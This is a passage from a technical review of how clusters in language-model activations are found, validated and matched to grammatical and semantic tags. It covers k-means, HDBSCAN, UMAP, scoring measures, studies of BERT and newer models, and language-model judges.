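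The solution with the lower squared error looks less sensible than the other. Squaring gives the distance to 30 so much weight that k-means uses one of its two clusters for a single stray token and merges two groups that are clearly separate. Ward's method, cut at two clusters, gives the same result.

Both methods assign every token to a cluster, so 100% coverage is uninformative. Both also split data that contain no clusters. For example, k-means with k = 2 divides a hundred evenly spaced points on a line into two halves. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* reduces the problem of forced assignment by recording a margin for each token's assignment to one of 64 clusters and giving most weight to tokens with a margin of at least 0.15 when naming a cluster.

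The choice of k can also change what kind of role the clusters appear to have. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies k-means to the output vectors of OLMoE-1B-7B, one per vocabulary item, at several values of k. Its examples include clusters of word stems at k = 10, three-digit numbers at k = 50, economic terms at k = 1,000 and terms for bees at k = 5,000. These examples are selected, and they come from vocabulary vectors rather than activations. Still, someone might conclude that the model organises words by form after looking only at k = 10, or by topic after looking only at k = 5,000.

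### HDBSCAN, with and without a projection

HDBSCAN finds dense regions of tokens separated by sparse ones. It first computes each token's core distance, which is the distance to its nth nearest neighbour. With n = 1, the core distance is 1 for the first five tokens and 19 for the token at 30. The algorithm then replaces the distance between two tokens with the largest of that distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated tokens further from other tokens.

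Next it joins all the tokens with the shortest set of links, which here have lengths 1, 1, 8, 1 and 19, and cuts them from longest to shortest. Suppose the minimum cluster size is two. Cutting the link of 19 detaches a single token, which is too small to be a cluster and becomes noise. Cutting the link of 8 leaves {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11}, both large enough to be clusters, so this counts as a genuine split. Cutting the links of length 1 leaves only single tokens.

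To choose between the parent and its two children, HDBSCAN scores each cluster by the range of 1/distance over which its members stay together, summed over its members. The group {0, 1, 2} lasts from distance 8 down to distance 1 and scores 3 × (1 − 1/8) ≈ 2.6, and {10, 11} scores 1.75. The whole set scores less than 0.7, so HDBSCAN keeps the two smaller clusters and leaves out 30. *Beyond Linear Concepts* uses another option that skips the scoring and takes the smallest clusters, at the ends of the tree.

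HDBSCAN does not require the number of clusters as input, but the minimum cluster size has much the same influence on the result. If we raise it from two to three in the example, {10, 11} is too small to be a cluster and no genuine split remains. By default, the standard implementation does not return the whole set as a single cluster, so it labels all six tokens as noise. *Beyond Linear Concepts* uses a minimum of 50, so a word sense that occurs 40 times in the sample cannot form its own cluster.

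Leaving tokens out can be an advantage. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), which clusters sentences, leaves out ambiguous material to keep the clusters semantically pure. But when the aim is to measure how much of a text falls into linguistic groups, this filtering makes the result look better than it is, because it removes the ambiguous cases. A purity score is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage, the share of tokens placed in clusters, which has a median of about 45% in *Beyond Linear Concepts*.

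In hundreds of dimensions, most tokens are about equally far apart, which makes density hard to estimate. Many studies therefore first use UMAP to project the activations into fewer dimensions. UMAP links each token to its nearest neighbours and gives closer neighbours larger weights. It then places the tokens in the smaller space so that linked tokens lie close together and others lie apart. *Beyond Linear Concepts* uses 30 neighbours and 50 dimensions.

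UMAP's weights depend on local distances, so each token's link to its nearest neighbour gets the full weight of 1, however far away that neighbour is. The token at 30 is therefore linked to the token at 11 as strongly as the token at 10 is, and the projection may put it right beside them. It can then end up in a cluster, although HDBSCAN would have left it out. UMAP also pushes unlinked tokens apart, so it can create gaps in a continuous cloud of tokens.

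*Beyond Linear Concepts* compares distances between tokens before and after the UMAP projection. The typical discrepancy is 10 to 12 times the average original distance in early layers and 3 to 4 times in later ones. These figures combine distortion with a difference in scale. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, whereas UMAP's coordinates have an arbitrary scale, so even a projection that preserved every shape perfectly could produce a large discrepancy. We therefore can't use the ratio to determine how much of the cluster structure came from UMAP.

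### Nearness that runs one way

Nearest-neighbour links can be one-way, even though distance is symmetric. Among the numbers 10, 11 and 30, for example, the nearest neighbour of 30 is 11, but the nearest neighbour of 11 is 10. Any method built on neighbour links therefore needs a rule for one-way links. UMAP keeps them. If the link from one token to another has weight a and the reverse link has weight b, the combined weight is a + b − ab, which is 1 whenever either weight is 1.

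Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, take the stricter option but measure nearness by the model's predictions instead of its activations. They hid or replaced tokens in Wikipedia text and recorded which ones a six-layer BERT guessed in their place. They link two vocabulary items only if the model confuses each with the other more than 5% as often as it guesses correctly. A cluster contains all the items connected by these links, directly or through other items.

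About 20,000 tokens formed clusters of one, and most of the other clusters were pairs. Even with mutual links, chains connected words with different meanings. For example, "can" joined the cluster of months through "may", and intermediate words connected "produce" to "promote". HDBSCAN also builds clusters from chains, so two members of a cluster may be quite unlike each other, as long as the tokens between them are dense enough. In a k-means cluster, by contrast, each member is closer to its own centroid than to any other.

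### How the algorithms compare in practice

The methods differ enormously in cost. The runs below used different hardware and data, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Leaves tokens out? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Number of clusters | No | 450 GB and 14 processor-hours for 245,000 words |
| K-means | Number of clusters | No | 14 GB and 9 processor-hours for 906,000 words |
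| HDBSCAN | Minimum size, neighbour count | Yes | Time can grow with the square of the number of tokens |
| UMAP, then HDBSCAN | The same, plus dimensions and neighbours for UMAP | Yes | A practical limit of about 100,000 tokens in *Beyond Linear Concepts* |
| VQLC | Number of codes, network design | No | 2.5 GB and 9 minutes for 500,000 tokens |

Ward's method needs a lot of memory because it compares every pair of words. For 245,000 words there are about 30 billion pairs, and storing their distances at eight bytes each takes about 240 GB, not counting working space.

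The figures for Ward and k-means come from Hawasly and colleagues, who also tested a compromise called the Leaders algorithm. It goes through the data once and adds each word to an earlier word's group if the distance between the two is below a threshold. Ward's method then clusters only the group averages. The result depends on the order of the words and on the threshold.

To judge quality, they fine-tuned BERT to predict part-of-speech tags and measured the percentage of last-layer clusters in which at least 95% of the words shared a tag. On the same 245,000 words, Ward's method reached 48% and k-means 60%. On the full 906,000, k-means reached 68% and Leaders 62%. Switching from Ward's method to k-means therefore added about 12 points, and the extra data added about 8 more. K-means also did better in most tests with two other sets of tags, although Leaders was slightly ahead in a few.

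Fine-tuning had already pushed the activations towards the tags, which makes this an easy test. K-means works best on compact, rounded clusters, which training a classifier on top of a layer may well produce. The ranking could differ in a model not fine-tuned for tagging.

Yu and colleagues replace clustering with a small trained network, VQLC. An encoder transforms each activation, the network replaces the result with the nearest of the 400 learned vectors, or codes, in its codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from that code alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the encoder's outputs close to their codes. Each code moves towards a running average of the outputs assigned to it, and any code unused for 100 steps gets a new position. The assignment and averaging are essentially k-means in a space that the network reshapes during training.

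The comparison of VQLC with k-means and hierarchical clustering covered 12 settings, combining three kinds of text (movie reviews, toxic comments and news articles) with four models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B). The main test removes the direction of a cluster's average vector from the activation the model uses to classify the text, then measures how much the model's confidence changes. VQLC produced the largest change in 7 settings, including 5 of the 6 with Llama or Qwen, and k-means did so in the other 5. Some margins were tiny. On news articles with BERT, the winning method scored 0.749 and hierarchical clustering scored 0.748.

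The test compares more than the quality of the grouping, because the two methods also remove different kinds of directions. VQLC's average vectors come from the encoder's output, while those of k-means come from the activations themselves. Three language model judges preferred VQLC's clusters in 8 of the 12 settings, but the prompt template has a slot for each method's name, so the judges may have known which method produced which clusters.

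VQLC and k-means took similar times for 500,000 tokens, but k-means needed 17.5 GB of memory. VQLC uses less memory because it processes the tokens in small batches, and k-means has a batched version too. The evidence favours both methods over hierarchical clustering for large samples, but gives only a modest reason to prefer VQLC's learned codebook to k-means.

### Checking that the clusters exist

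None of these comparisons shows that the activations form separate groups. Yu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on news articles with codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 codes, and the confidence change was 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712 respectively. Because the score varies so little with the number of codes, we can't use it to tell how many groups there are, or whether the codes simply divide a continuous distribution.

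Density-based clustering validation (DBCV) addresses this more directly. For each cluster it compares the sparsest stretch inside with the gap to the nearest other cluster:

(gap outside − sparsest stretch inside) / the larger of the two

DBCV adjusts distances for density, but this example uses plain distances for simplicity. For {0, 1, 2}, the gap is 8 and the largest internal step is 1, so the score is (8 − 1)/8 = 0.875. Each half of the evenly spaced line scores 0 because the gap between the halves is no wider than the steps inside them. The overall score is the average of the cluster scores weighted by size, with noise points counted as zero. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the median in *Beyond Linear Concepts* was 0.27.

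A positive score is weaker evidence if the analyst computes it on UMAP's coordinates, since UMAP may have created the gaps. It is also weaker if the analyst chose the settings to maximise it, since a search over many settings will find some that score well even in structureless data. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) selects HDBSCAN's minimum size and neighbour count this way when clustering social media posts, which is a reasonable way to get usable topics.

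Another check is to repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds and new samples of documents, then compare which tokens end up together. Sampling whole documents is safer than sampling tokens, because a cluster that depends on one long article will disappear when that article is left out. *Beyond Linear Concepts* uses a single fixed seed for UMAP, so it doesn't measure how its results vary across UMAP seeds. Yu and colleagues ran VQLC and k-means with three seeds and usually got very similar scores, but two runs can score the same and still divide the tokens quite differently.

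Comparisons of cluster memberships must also account for chance agreement. The Rand index is the share of token pairs on which two clusterings agree, either by putting both tokens together or by keeping them apart. With 600 clusters of equal size, two random clusterings agree on 99.7% of pairs, because almost every pair is apart in both. The adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond Linear Concepts* extends the Rand index to partial memberships in its alignment score but does not adjust for chance, so a high score needs to be compared with the score for shuffled memberships.

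The most direct test for slices is to repeat the analysis on a cloud that has no clusters. The analyst draws as many random points as there are tokens from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. This cloud has the same dominant dimensions and correlations, but only one dense region. The analyst then applies every step used on the activations, including UMAP and any search over settings. If the random points yield about as many clusters, with similar coverage and DBCV, the original clusters are probably slices or products of the method.

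The test needs adapting for a single text. A few hundred tokens cannot span all of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the artificial cloud fills only the directions that the text's activations cover. Activations can also look more clustered than the Gaussian cloud for trivial reasons. For example, thousands of near-identical vectors for "the" form a dense clump that no Gaussian would produce. An analyst can keep one occurrence of each word form to see whether any clusters remain without such repeats.

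## Matching clusters to grammatical and semantic tags

To test whether clusters have grammatical or semantic roles, researchers usually tag every token, for example as a noun or a verb, and measure how well the clusters match the tags. Different scores for this match can rank the same clusterings in opposite orders. The choice of tags matters as much as the choice of score. In one study of BERT, the clusters appeared mainly grammatical under automatic tagging but mainly semantic when people labelled them.

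### Scoring a match

Take 100 tokens, 60 of them nouns and 40 verbs, in two clusters:

| | Nouns | Verbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Cluster B | 10 | 30 | 40 |

A cluster's purity is the share of its tokens that have the cluster's most common tag. Purity is 83% for A and 75% for B. Many studies set a purity threshold, often 90%, and report the share of clusters that reach it. Here that share is 0%, but it would be 50% with a threshold of 80% and 100% with a threshold of 75%.

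Overall purity is calculated over tokens instead of clusters. We label each cluster with its most common tag, then find the percentage of tokens whose own tag matches that label. In this example, it is (50 + 30) / 100 = 80%. Putting all 100 tokens in one cluster would give 60%, so the clustering improves on that by 20 percentage points. Researchers who study parts of speech call this score many-to-one accuracy, because many clusters can take the same tag.

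The adjusted Rand index can compare clusters with tags just as it compares two clusterings. In the example, 1,750 pairs of tokens share both a cluster and a tag. There are 2,550 pairs that share a cluster, 2,550 that share a tag and 4,950 pairs in all, so chance alone would give 2,550 × 2,550 / 4,950 ≈ 1,314 pairs that share both. A perfect match would give 2,550. The index is the distance covered from chance to perfection:

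(1,750 − 1,314) / (2,550 − 1,314) ≈ 0.35

The V-measure uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In the example, the tag of a random token has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Once we know the token's cluster, 0.71 bits remain, so knowing the cluster removes 26% of the uncertainty. This fraction is the homogeneity, and it is 1 if every cluster contains only one tag. Completeness is the fraction of the uncertainty about the cluster that is removed by knowing the tag. It is 1 if all the tokens with a given tag are in the same cluster. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness. Because the table in the example is symmetric, both are 0.26, and the V-measure is therefore also 0.26.

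Another score, B-cubed, is computed token by token. A token's precision is the share of tokens in its cluster that have the same tag, and its recall is the share of tokens with its tag that are in its cluster. The B-cubed F1 is the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall over all tokens.

The same 100 tokens can be clustered in other ways, and the scores disagree about which is best:

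| Clustering | Clusters at 90% purity | Overall purity | Adjusted Rand | V-measure | B-cubed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Everything in one cluster | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Six clusters of 10 nouns, four of 10 verbs | 100% | 100% | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 100 clusters of one token | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Putting each token in its own cluster gives 100% purity but no information about grammar. It also gives almost the same V-measure as A and B, because perfect homogeneity makes up for poor completeness. B-cubed is as high for a single cluster containing every token as it is for A and B. Only the adjusted Rand index is zero for both of these useless clusterings, but its score for the ten perfectly pure clusters is half that of A and B.

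Splitting the nouns six ways is an error if we want to know whether the clusters match the parts of speech one to one, but not if we want to know whether the tokens in each cluster share a part of speech, since a cluster of surnames and a cluster of cities can both consist of nouns. Purity suits the second question, provided the clusters are large enough that they are unlikely to be pure by chance. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing only "good" and "great", which would count as a match for "adjective". If we paired our 100 tokens at random, about half the pairs would be pure.

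Shuffling the tags and scoring again gives a baseline for any of these measures. *Unsupervised Classification of English Words Based on Phonological Information* (2025) grouped English words by sound, compared the groups with the words' Germanic or Latinate origins, and tested the result against a shuffled baseline. The V-measure was significantly above the baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), even though the match was weak, at only 0.198.

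### A thousand clusters in each layer of BERT

Much of the later work on corpus clusters follows *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* by Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022). They studied the 12-layer version of BERT, which is small by current standards. They took 250,000 news sentences, about 5 million tokens, and reduced them to about 210,000 tokens by dropping words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class words (small, fixed groups such as determiners and prepositions). They then used Ward's method to form 1,000 clusters in each layer.

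The average cluster therefore had about 210 tokens from at least 21 different words, so repetition of a single word can't explain most of the matches.

Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers to tag the words, took two further sets of categories from existing word lists, and counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same label. The last layer gave these results:

| Kind of label | Share of clusters that match |
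|---|---|
| Part of speech (44 tags) | 30% |
| Casing, such as an initial capital | 23% |
| Semantic tag (73 tags) | 10% |
| CCG supertag, the way a word combines with its neighbours (1,272 tags) | 9% |
| Chunk tag, the word's place in a short phrase (22 tags) | 6% |
| WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings | 4% |
| First word of the sentence | 3.5% |
| Shared letter sequence | 2% |
| LIWC, a list of psychological word categories | 1.5% |
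| Suffix | 0.5% |

The rows overlap because a cluster of surnames can match as capitalised words, proper nouns and names of people. The classifiers were also built on BERT, so they may mistag some of the same words that BERT's activations put in the wrong cluster. This would raise the scores a little.

When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of matching clusters rose to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser categories than those in the tag set. That may be right, but merging tags can only raise a cluster's purity, so part of the increase was guaranteed. Merging the same tags into nine arbitrary classes would show how much of the increase comes from merging alone.

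The low figure for chunk tags is harder to explain by the size of the tag set, which has only 22 tags. These tags mark whether a word begins a phrase or continues it. In "raised fees", "fees" begins a noun phrase, while in "the fees" it continues one. A cluster of plural nouns would usually contain both cases and so fail the 90% test. The clusters therefore seem to reflect a token's word type much more than its position in a phrase.

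### Layer by layer

In BERT's embedding layer (the looked-up vectors, before any attention), most clusters grouped words that shared letter sequences, and such clusters became steadily rarer in later layers. They formed because Dalvi and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces when BERT's tokenizer split a word, so two words with a piece in common started out close together. Their sample contained only rare words, which BERT splits most, so it probably exaggerates the effect.

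Clusters of words that share a suffix were most frequent in the lower-middle layers. Matches with parts of speech, semantic tags, chunk tags and supertags were rare in the lowest layers and common from the middle layers upward. Casing matches increased with depth. Clusters of sentence-initial words appeared only in the last layers, although the embedding layer's vectors already include the token's position.

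By contrast, matches to WordNet and LIWC fell after the middle layers. Both list words without their context, so "bank" has the same entries in every sentence. An embedding layer that gives "bank" nearly the same vector everywhere fits such a list well. When later layers separate the lender sense of "bank" from the riverside sense, the fit gets worse even though the activations carry more information about meaning. Whether this information seems to increase or decrease with depth therefore depends on whether the tags take context into account.

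Dalvi and colleagues plot each kind of match as a fraction of its own highest value, so the curves show the layer at which each category peaks but can't be used to compare the number of matches between categories. Suffixes have a clear peak, for example, but casing matches outnumber suffix matches by more than 40 to 1 even at the last layer, where many lexical categories are at their lowest.

### What people saw in the same clusters

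Three annotators then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the 1,000 in the last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with the sentences available for context, and judged whether it was meaningful. If it was, they gave it one or more labels. In the final judgment, 243 clusters (87.1%) were meaningful. The annotators also examined 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters in the tree and found that 142 of them (75.9%) would form a meaningful larger group.

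Of 174 different labels, 152 were semantic, 11 were lexical, 10 were morphological and one was syntactic. The automatic tags had given nearly the opposite result, with three times as many matches for parts of speech as for semantic tags.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the labels were classified and counted. Dalvi and colleagues filed "noun", "verb" and other parts of speech under morphology, so the ten morphological labels are what most people would call grammatical. The one syntactic label was "first word of the sentence". The figures also count labels rather than clusters, so twenty clusters of names from twenty countries would add twenty semantic labels but only one grammatical one, "proper noun". Because there are many more countries and sports than parts of speech, most labels would be semantic even if every cluster had one label of each kind.

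The instructions also favoured semantic labels, since annotators had to name a cluster by its semantics first and its syntax second. The automatic semantic tags had the opposite bias. They include "organisation" and "past tense" but nothing for ice hockey or medicine, so the tagger had no suitable category for a cluster of hockey terms that an annotator could label at once.

One cluster contained places in Germany, so "proper nouns" and "German places" both describe it, and neither match shows which property grouped the tokens. The split between neighbouring clusters is better evidence. BERT had two adjacent clusters of decimal numbers, one of percentages and one of sums of money. Part of speech cannot explain this split, because both clusters match the tag "cardinal number". The split could reflect either meaning or the next word, which is likely to be "percent" in one cluster and "million"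 or "billion" in the other.

The 87.1% figure also needs a baseline, because people are good at finding themes in a list of words. We don't know how many random groups of rare news words the annotators would have called meaningful. Mixing some random groups in with the real ones would have shown this. The reported agreement (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) compares each annotator with the consolidated answer, which drew on the annotators' judgements, so agreement between annotators may have been lower.

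### What the word filter removed

Excluding closed-class and frequent words from the sample removed many of the clearest tests of whether clusters reflect grammar. "That" introduces a clause in "she said that it rained" and modifies a noun in "that bank". If its occurrences fell into separate clusters by function, spelling could not explain the split. Common words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "work" and "run", offer the same test, but most would have been too frequent for the sample.

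The remaining words are poorly suited to finding grammatical clusters. In news text, words that occur between two and ten times in 5 million are very often names, and Sajjad and colleagues noted the large number of proper nouns in a second sample they drew with these frequency limits. Names have almost identical grammar but differ in nationality, profession and sport, so clusters of names can hardly differ in anything except meaning and spelling. This sample partly explains the annotators' long list of semantic labels. Hawasly and colleagues found that a similar filter halved the share of part-of-speech tags with a matching cluster in Llama-2, which suggests that the effect is large.

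### The same test on seven models

In their main experiment, Sajjad and colleagues reversed the frequency rule. They kept about 25,000 words that occurred at least ten times and took ten occurrences of each. They grouped the activations from each layer of seven models into 1,000 clusters and again required a 90% match. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | Any category | Part of speech | Broad part of speech | Semantic tag | Broad semantic tag |
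|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 47% | 13% | 42% | 7% | 15% |
| BERT, uncased | 50% | 16% | 43% | 9% | 18% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66% | 26% | 53% | 16% | 26% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72% | 24% | 47% | 11% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 50% | 18% | 43% | 10% | 20% |
| ALBERT | 52% | 17% | 42% | 9% | 17% |
| XLNet | 44% | 17% | 39% | 10% | 18% |

For cased BERT, 13% of clusters match a part of speech, compared with 30% in the earlier study. Averaging over layers explains some of the drop, because few clusters in the lower layers match a part of speech. The different words may explain the rest, since a sample full of names produces many clusters of proper nouns. Both studies used the same model, number of clusters and threshold, so reports should always name the sample behind a figure like "30% of clusters are grammatical".

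The new sample restores some closed-class words, but too few to be useful. English has only a few dozen determiners, and at ten occurrences each they would fill one or two clusters of average size.

The two multilingual models, XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual BERT, have the highest totals. Sajjad and colleagues speculate that learning many languages is a harder task that makes a model learn more about grammar. These models' high matches with parts of speech support this. But shared letter sequences, which account for up to 48% of clusters in the study, dominate the multilingual models' clusters. These models cover many languages with one vocabulary, so they cut words into smaller pieces, and a shared piece such as "-ing" can produce a grammatical match by itself.

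The amount of matching is also a poor guide to how good a model is. XLNet has the lowest total in the table but does better than BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks.

Grammatical matches were most common around layers 8 to 10. They stayed common through BERT's final layer but dropped sharply in the last layers of XLNet and multilingual BERT. In ALBERT, which repeats a single layer, their frequency varied little with depth. These trends held with both 600 and 1,000 clusters and in the second sample of words, so they are more reliable than the percentages.

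Many of the clusters that matched nothing had a simple description that the rule couldn't express. One contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with related meanings, so it matched no single verb tag. Allowing combinations of tags explains more clusters but makes the test easier to pass, because any cluster will pass if enough tags can be combined.

### Inducing parts of speech from activations

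A stricter approach uses exactly as many clusters as there are tags, which rules out high scores from tiny clusters. This is an old problem called part-of-speech induction. *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (Gupta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to BERT and multilingual BERT, using about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with 45 tags.

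They averaged each word's activations over the layers and clustered them with k-means and with their own method, SyntDEC. SyntDEC first trains a network to compress each activation into a shorter vector from which it can reconstruct the original. It then gives each token a degree of membership in every cluster and trains the network to concentrate each token's membership in fewer clusters. For example, a token that belongs 60% to one cluster and 40% to another of the same size gets a target of 69% and 31%. Because this training pulls tokens towards the centroids, the compactness of the final clusters is no evidence that the original activations were clustered. However, the training doesn't use the tags, so the match between clusters and tags is still informative.

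| Method | Many-to-one accuracy | V-measure |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, English BERT | 69.1% | not given |
| K-means, multilingual BERT | 72.4% | not given |
| SyntDEC, multilingual BERT | 77.6% | 0.725 |
| SyntDEC with added word endings | 79.5% | 0.739 |
| Best specialised system at the time | 80.8% | 0.741 |

Clusters in the activations clearly correspond to parts of speech to a large extent, but they may reflect only word form. A 2012 method that gives every occurrence of a word the same tag scored 80.2%, higher than any of the BERT results. Such a method can score well because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech.

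The experiments across languages are better evidence that the match between clusters and tags doesn't just reflect spelling. Gupta and colleagues learned 12 clusters from English and used them for nine other languages. Average accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 75.6% when they learned the clusters from each language. On Japanese, the English clusters reached 80.3% accuracy. English and Japanese share few written words apart from numerals, punctuation and some names, so most of that accuracy must come from something more abstract in multilingual BERT's activations.

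Many-to-one accuracy hides some large errors. When each tag can be matched to only one cluster, k-means scores 54.4% and SyntDEC 65.9% on the English 12-tag data. SyntDEC averages 76.5% when several clusters can share a tag.

The gap between many-to-one accuracy and V-measure is even larger for phrases. Gupta and colleagues supplied the boundaries of each phrase and clustered the phrases by type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase. With multilingual BERT, many-to-one accuracy was 79.6%, slightly higher than for parts of speech, but the V-measure was only 0.445. This is probably because a few types, above all noun phrases, make up most of the data, so labelling a mixed cluster "noun phrase" is usually right. Gupta and colleagues also represented each phrase by its first and last words, and a phrase that begins with "of" is easy to identify from that word alone.

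Clustering and supervised classification also differ in which layers yield the best syntactic results. A classifier trained on tagged examples recovered syntactic information about equally well from all layers of English BERT, while SyntDEC did better with the middle layers. Training on tags can help a classifier detect a weak signal, whereas clustering finds a property only if it accounts for much of the distance between tokens. A layer in which clustering finds no noun clusters may therefore still contain information about which tokens are nouns.

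### Categories drawn out by a yes-or-no question

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) combined the two approaches in *Asking without Telling*. They trained a classifier on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, but made it assign each "yes" to one of 32 hidden subclasses. The training labels didn't distinguish people, dates or places, so if one subclass filled up with dates, the distinction must have been prominent in the activations. Two extra terms in the training objective encouraged the classifier to use many subclasses and to assign each phrase clearly to one.

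They tested BERT-large and ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, along with a baseline that used only BERT's context-free embeddings. The B-cubed F1 scores were:

| Labels | Context-free baseline | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grammatical relations between words | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Phrase types | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Linguists' semantic roles (agent, patient and so on) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

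In the last two rows, BERT appears no better than the baseline because of the weakness of B-cubed shown in the worked example. For phrase types, the baseline put nearly everything into one subclass, which gave it a recall of 0.80. BERT used about eight subclasses and had a precision of 0.35, against the baseline's 0.22. On a measure corrected for chance, the baseline's subclasses gave close to zero information about the true labels on all the tasks.

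A classifier trained directly on the labels scored 0.87 for named entities and 0.84 for grammatical relations. BERT's activations therefore contain the standard grammatical relations, but a classifier that isn't given categories in advance forms different ones.

The categories that did stand out were often reasonable. BERT separated dates well (0.70), and ELMo did the same for people (0.81). Both had almost nothing corresponding to laws, events or languages, which scored 0.03 or less. Both models separated small numbers from those above about seven, rather than cardinals like "three" from ordinals like "third". They also split the agent role into several groups, which lowers recall but may make sense, since the agent of "eat" and the agent of "sell" do different things.

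### Evidence from newer models

Most studies of more recent models address related questions with different methods. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) learned a dictionary of 2,000 recurring activation patterns for each layer of Meta's LLaMA-3, using sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some patterns occurred only with one part of speech, such as possessive nouns, and others correlated strongly with one. With 2,000 patterns in every layer, a few strong correlations with rare tags could arise by chance. Checking the same patterns on another book would help test whether they did.

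*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared k-means clusters of word representations with categories defined by people, in BERT and in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families. In every model, the clusters matched the human categories significantly better than chance, including when measured by the adjusted Rand index. This supports the view that newer models have semantic clusters, though only for broad categories.

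Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of grammar in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They applied it to layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B on a corpus of about 252,000 hand-tagged tokens, and trained a classifier for each of 17 parts of speech. Most parts of speech were easy to recover. Closed-class words and punctuation were generally the easiest, and nouns and verbs were the easiest among the open classes. The words that the BERT studies left out are therefore among those whose part of speech is most clearly marked, at least in this model.

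Each part of speech corresponded to a group of directions in the dictionary rather than a single one, and related categories shared some directions. Bondielli and colleagues also gave every word a random tag and retrained the classifiers, and concluded that memorising words doesn't explain the results. Unlike the clustering methods, the original classifiers learned from the correct tags, so the study shows that parts of speech can be recovered from LLaMA-3, but not whether its tokens cluster by them.

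The effect of depth may differ between kinds of model. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, syntactic matches were highest in the early and middle layers, earlier than in most of the models for English. Word form could also explain many of these matches, and *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that word form and grammatical category are hard to separate completely. In six pretrained transformers, the vector for "walk" as a verb contained something beyond the separate contributions of "walk" and "verb", and this remainder grew from layer to layer.

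## Labelling clusters with a language model as judge

A tagger can find only the categories in its tag set, and labelling clusters by hand is slow. Dalvi and colleagues' three annotators covered 279 clusters from one layer of BERT. Many researchers now use a language model, usually called a judge, which can describe clusters in free text and label tens of thousands of them. Judges are good at detecting that the members of a cluster share a property, but there is much less evidence that they can tell whether that property is spelling, grammar or meaning.

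Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) took this approach early on in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, using ChatGPT to label 39,000 clusters. They found its labels accurate and semantically richer than human ones. But a richer label contains more claims about the cluster, any of which could be wrong.

### What the judge has to go on

The judge works from text rather than activations. It typically receives a list of the cluster's tokens, a few of the contexts they came from and sometimes the tokens that the model being studied predicts next. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, the judge is Mistral-Small-24B. For each cluster, it receives up to 20 of the most frequent tokens, four contexts and the ten most frequent next-token predictions. Each context ends at the clustered token, which is the right cutoff for models that read from left to right because later tokens can't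 affect its activation.

The judge names each cluster in two to six words in response to one prompt. In response to a separate prompt, it classifies the cluster as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear, and chooses whether the tokens and their contexts or the predicted next tokens explain it best. The second prompt leaves out the cluster's name, the model and the layer, so the judge can't rely on the common belief that early layers deal with syntax. The naming prompt includes the layer and, for layers at least 70% of the way through the model, an instruction to weight the predicted tokens heavily. If names in late layers refer more often to what comes next, that instruction may be the reason.

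The judge receives little evidence for each cluster, only four tokens in context, while an average cluster in this study has roughly 150. The classification prompt also keeps only the first 200 characters of each context. If a token comes later than that, the prompt omits the words just before it, which are usually the best clue to its grammatical function.

### Twenty thousand clusters in Llama and Qwen

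*Beyond Linear Concepts* covers nine model checkpoints: GPT-2, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and three training stages of Tulu 3, which starts from the same Llama base. It uses UMAP and HDBSCAN to cluster the same 100,000 token positions at every layer of a model. The median coverage of 0.45 and median validity score (DBCV) of 0.27 come from only five of the nine checkpoints, according to the study's list of models. Coverage falls from about 0.65 in early layers to about 0.4 in later ones, and validity tends to fall with it.

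The judge then classified every cluster from two of the models:

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, all layers together | 9,398 | 11,496 |
| Syntactic | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Semantic | 45.7% | 39.8% |
| Mixed | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Explained by the tokens and their contexts | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| Explained by these and also by the predicted next tokens | 6.6% | 3.7% |

The first three percentages add up to 99.9% for Llama and 100% for Qwen, so the judge almost never chose "unclear". Dalvi and colleagues' annotators found no meaning in about 13% of their clusters. Nearly all the clusters in the newer models may be meaningful, or the judge may find a pattern in any list of words.

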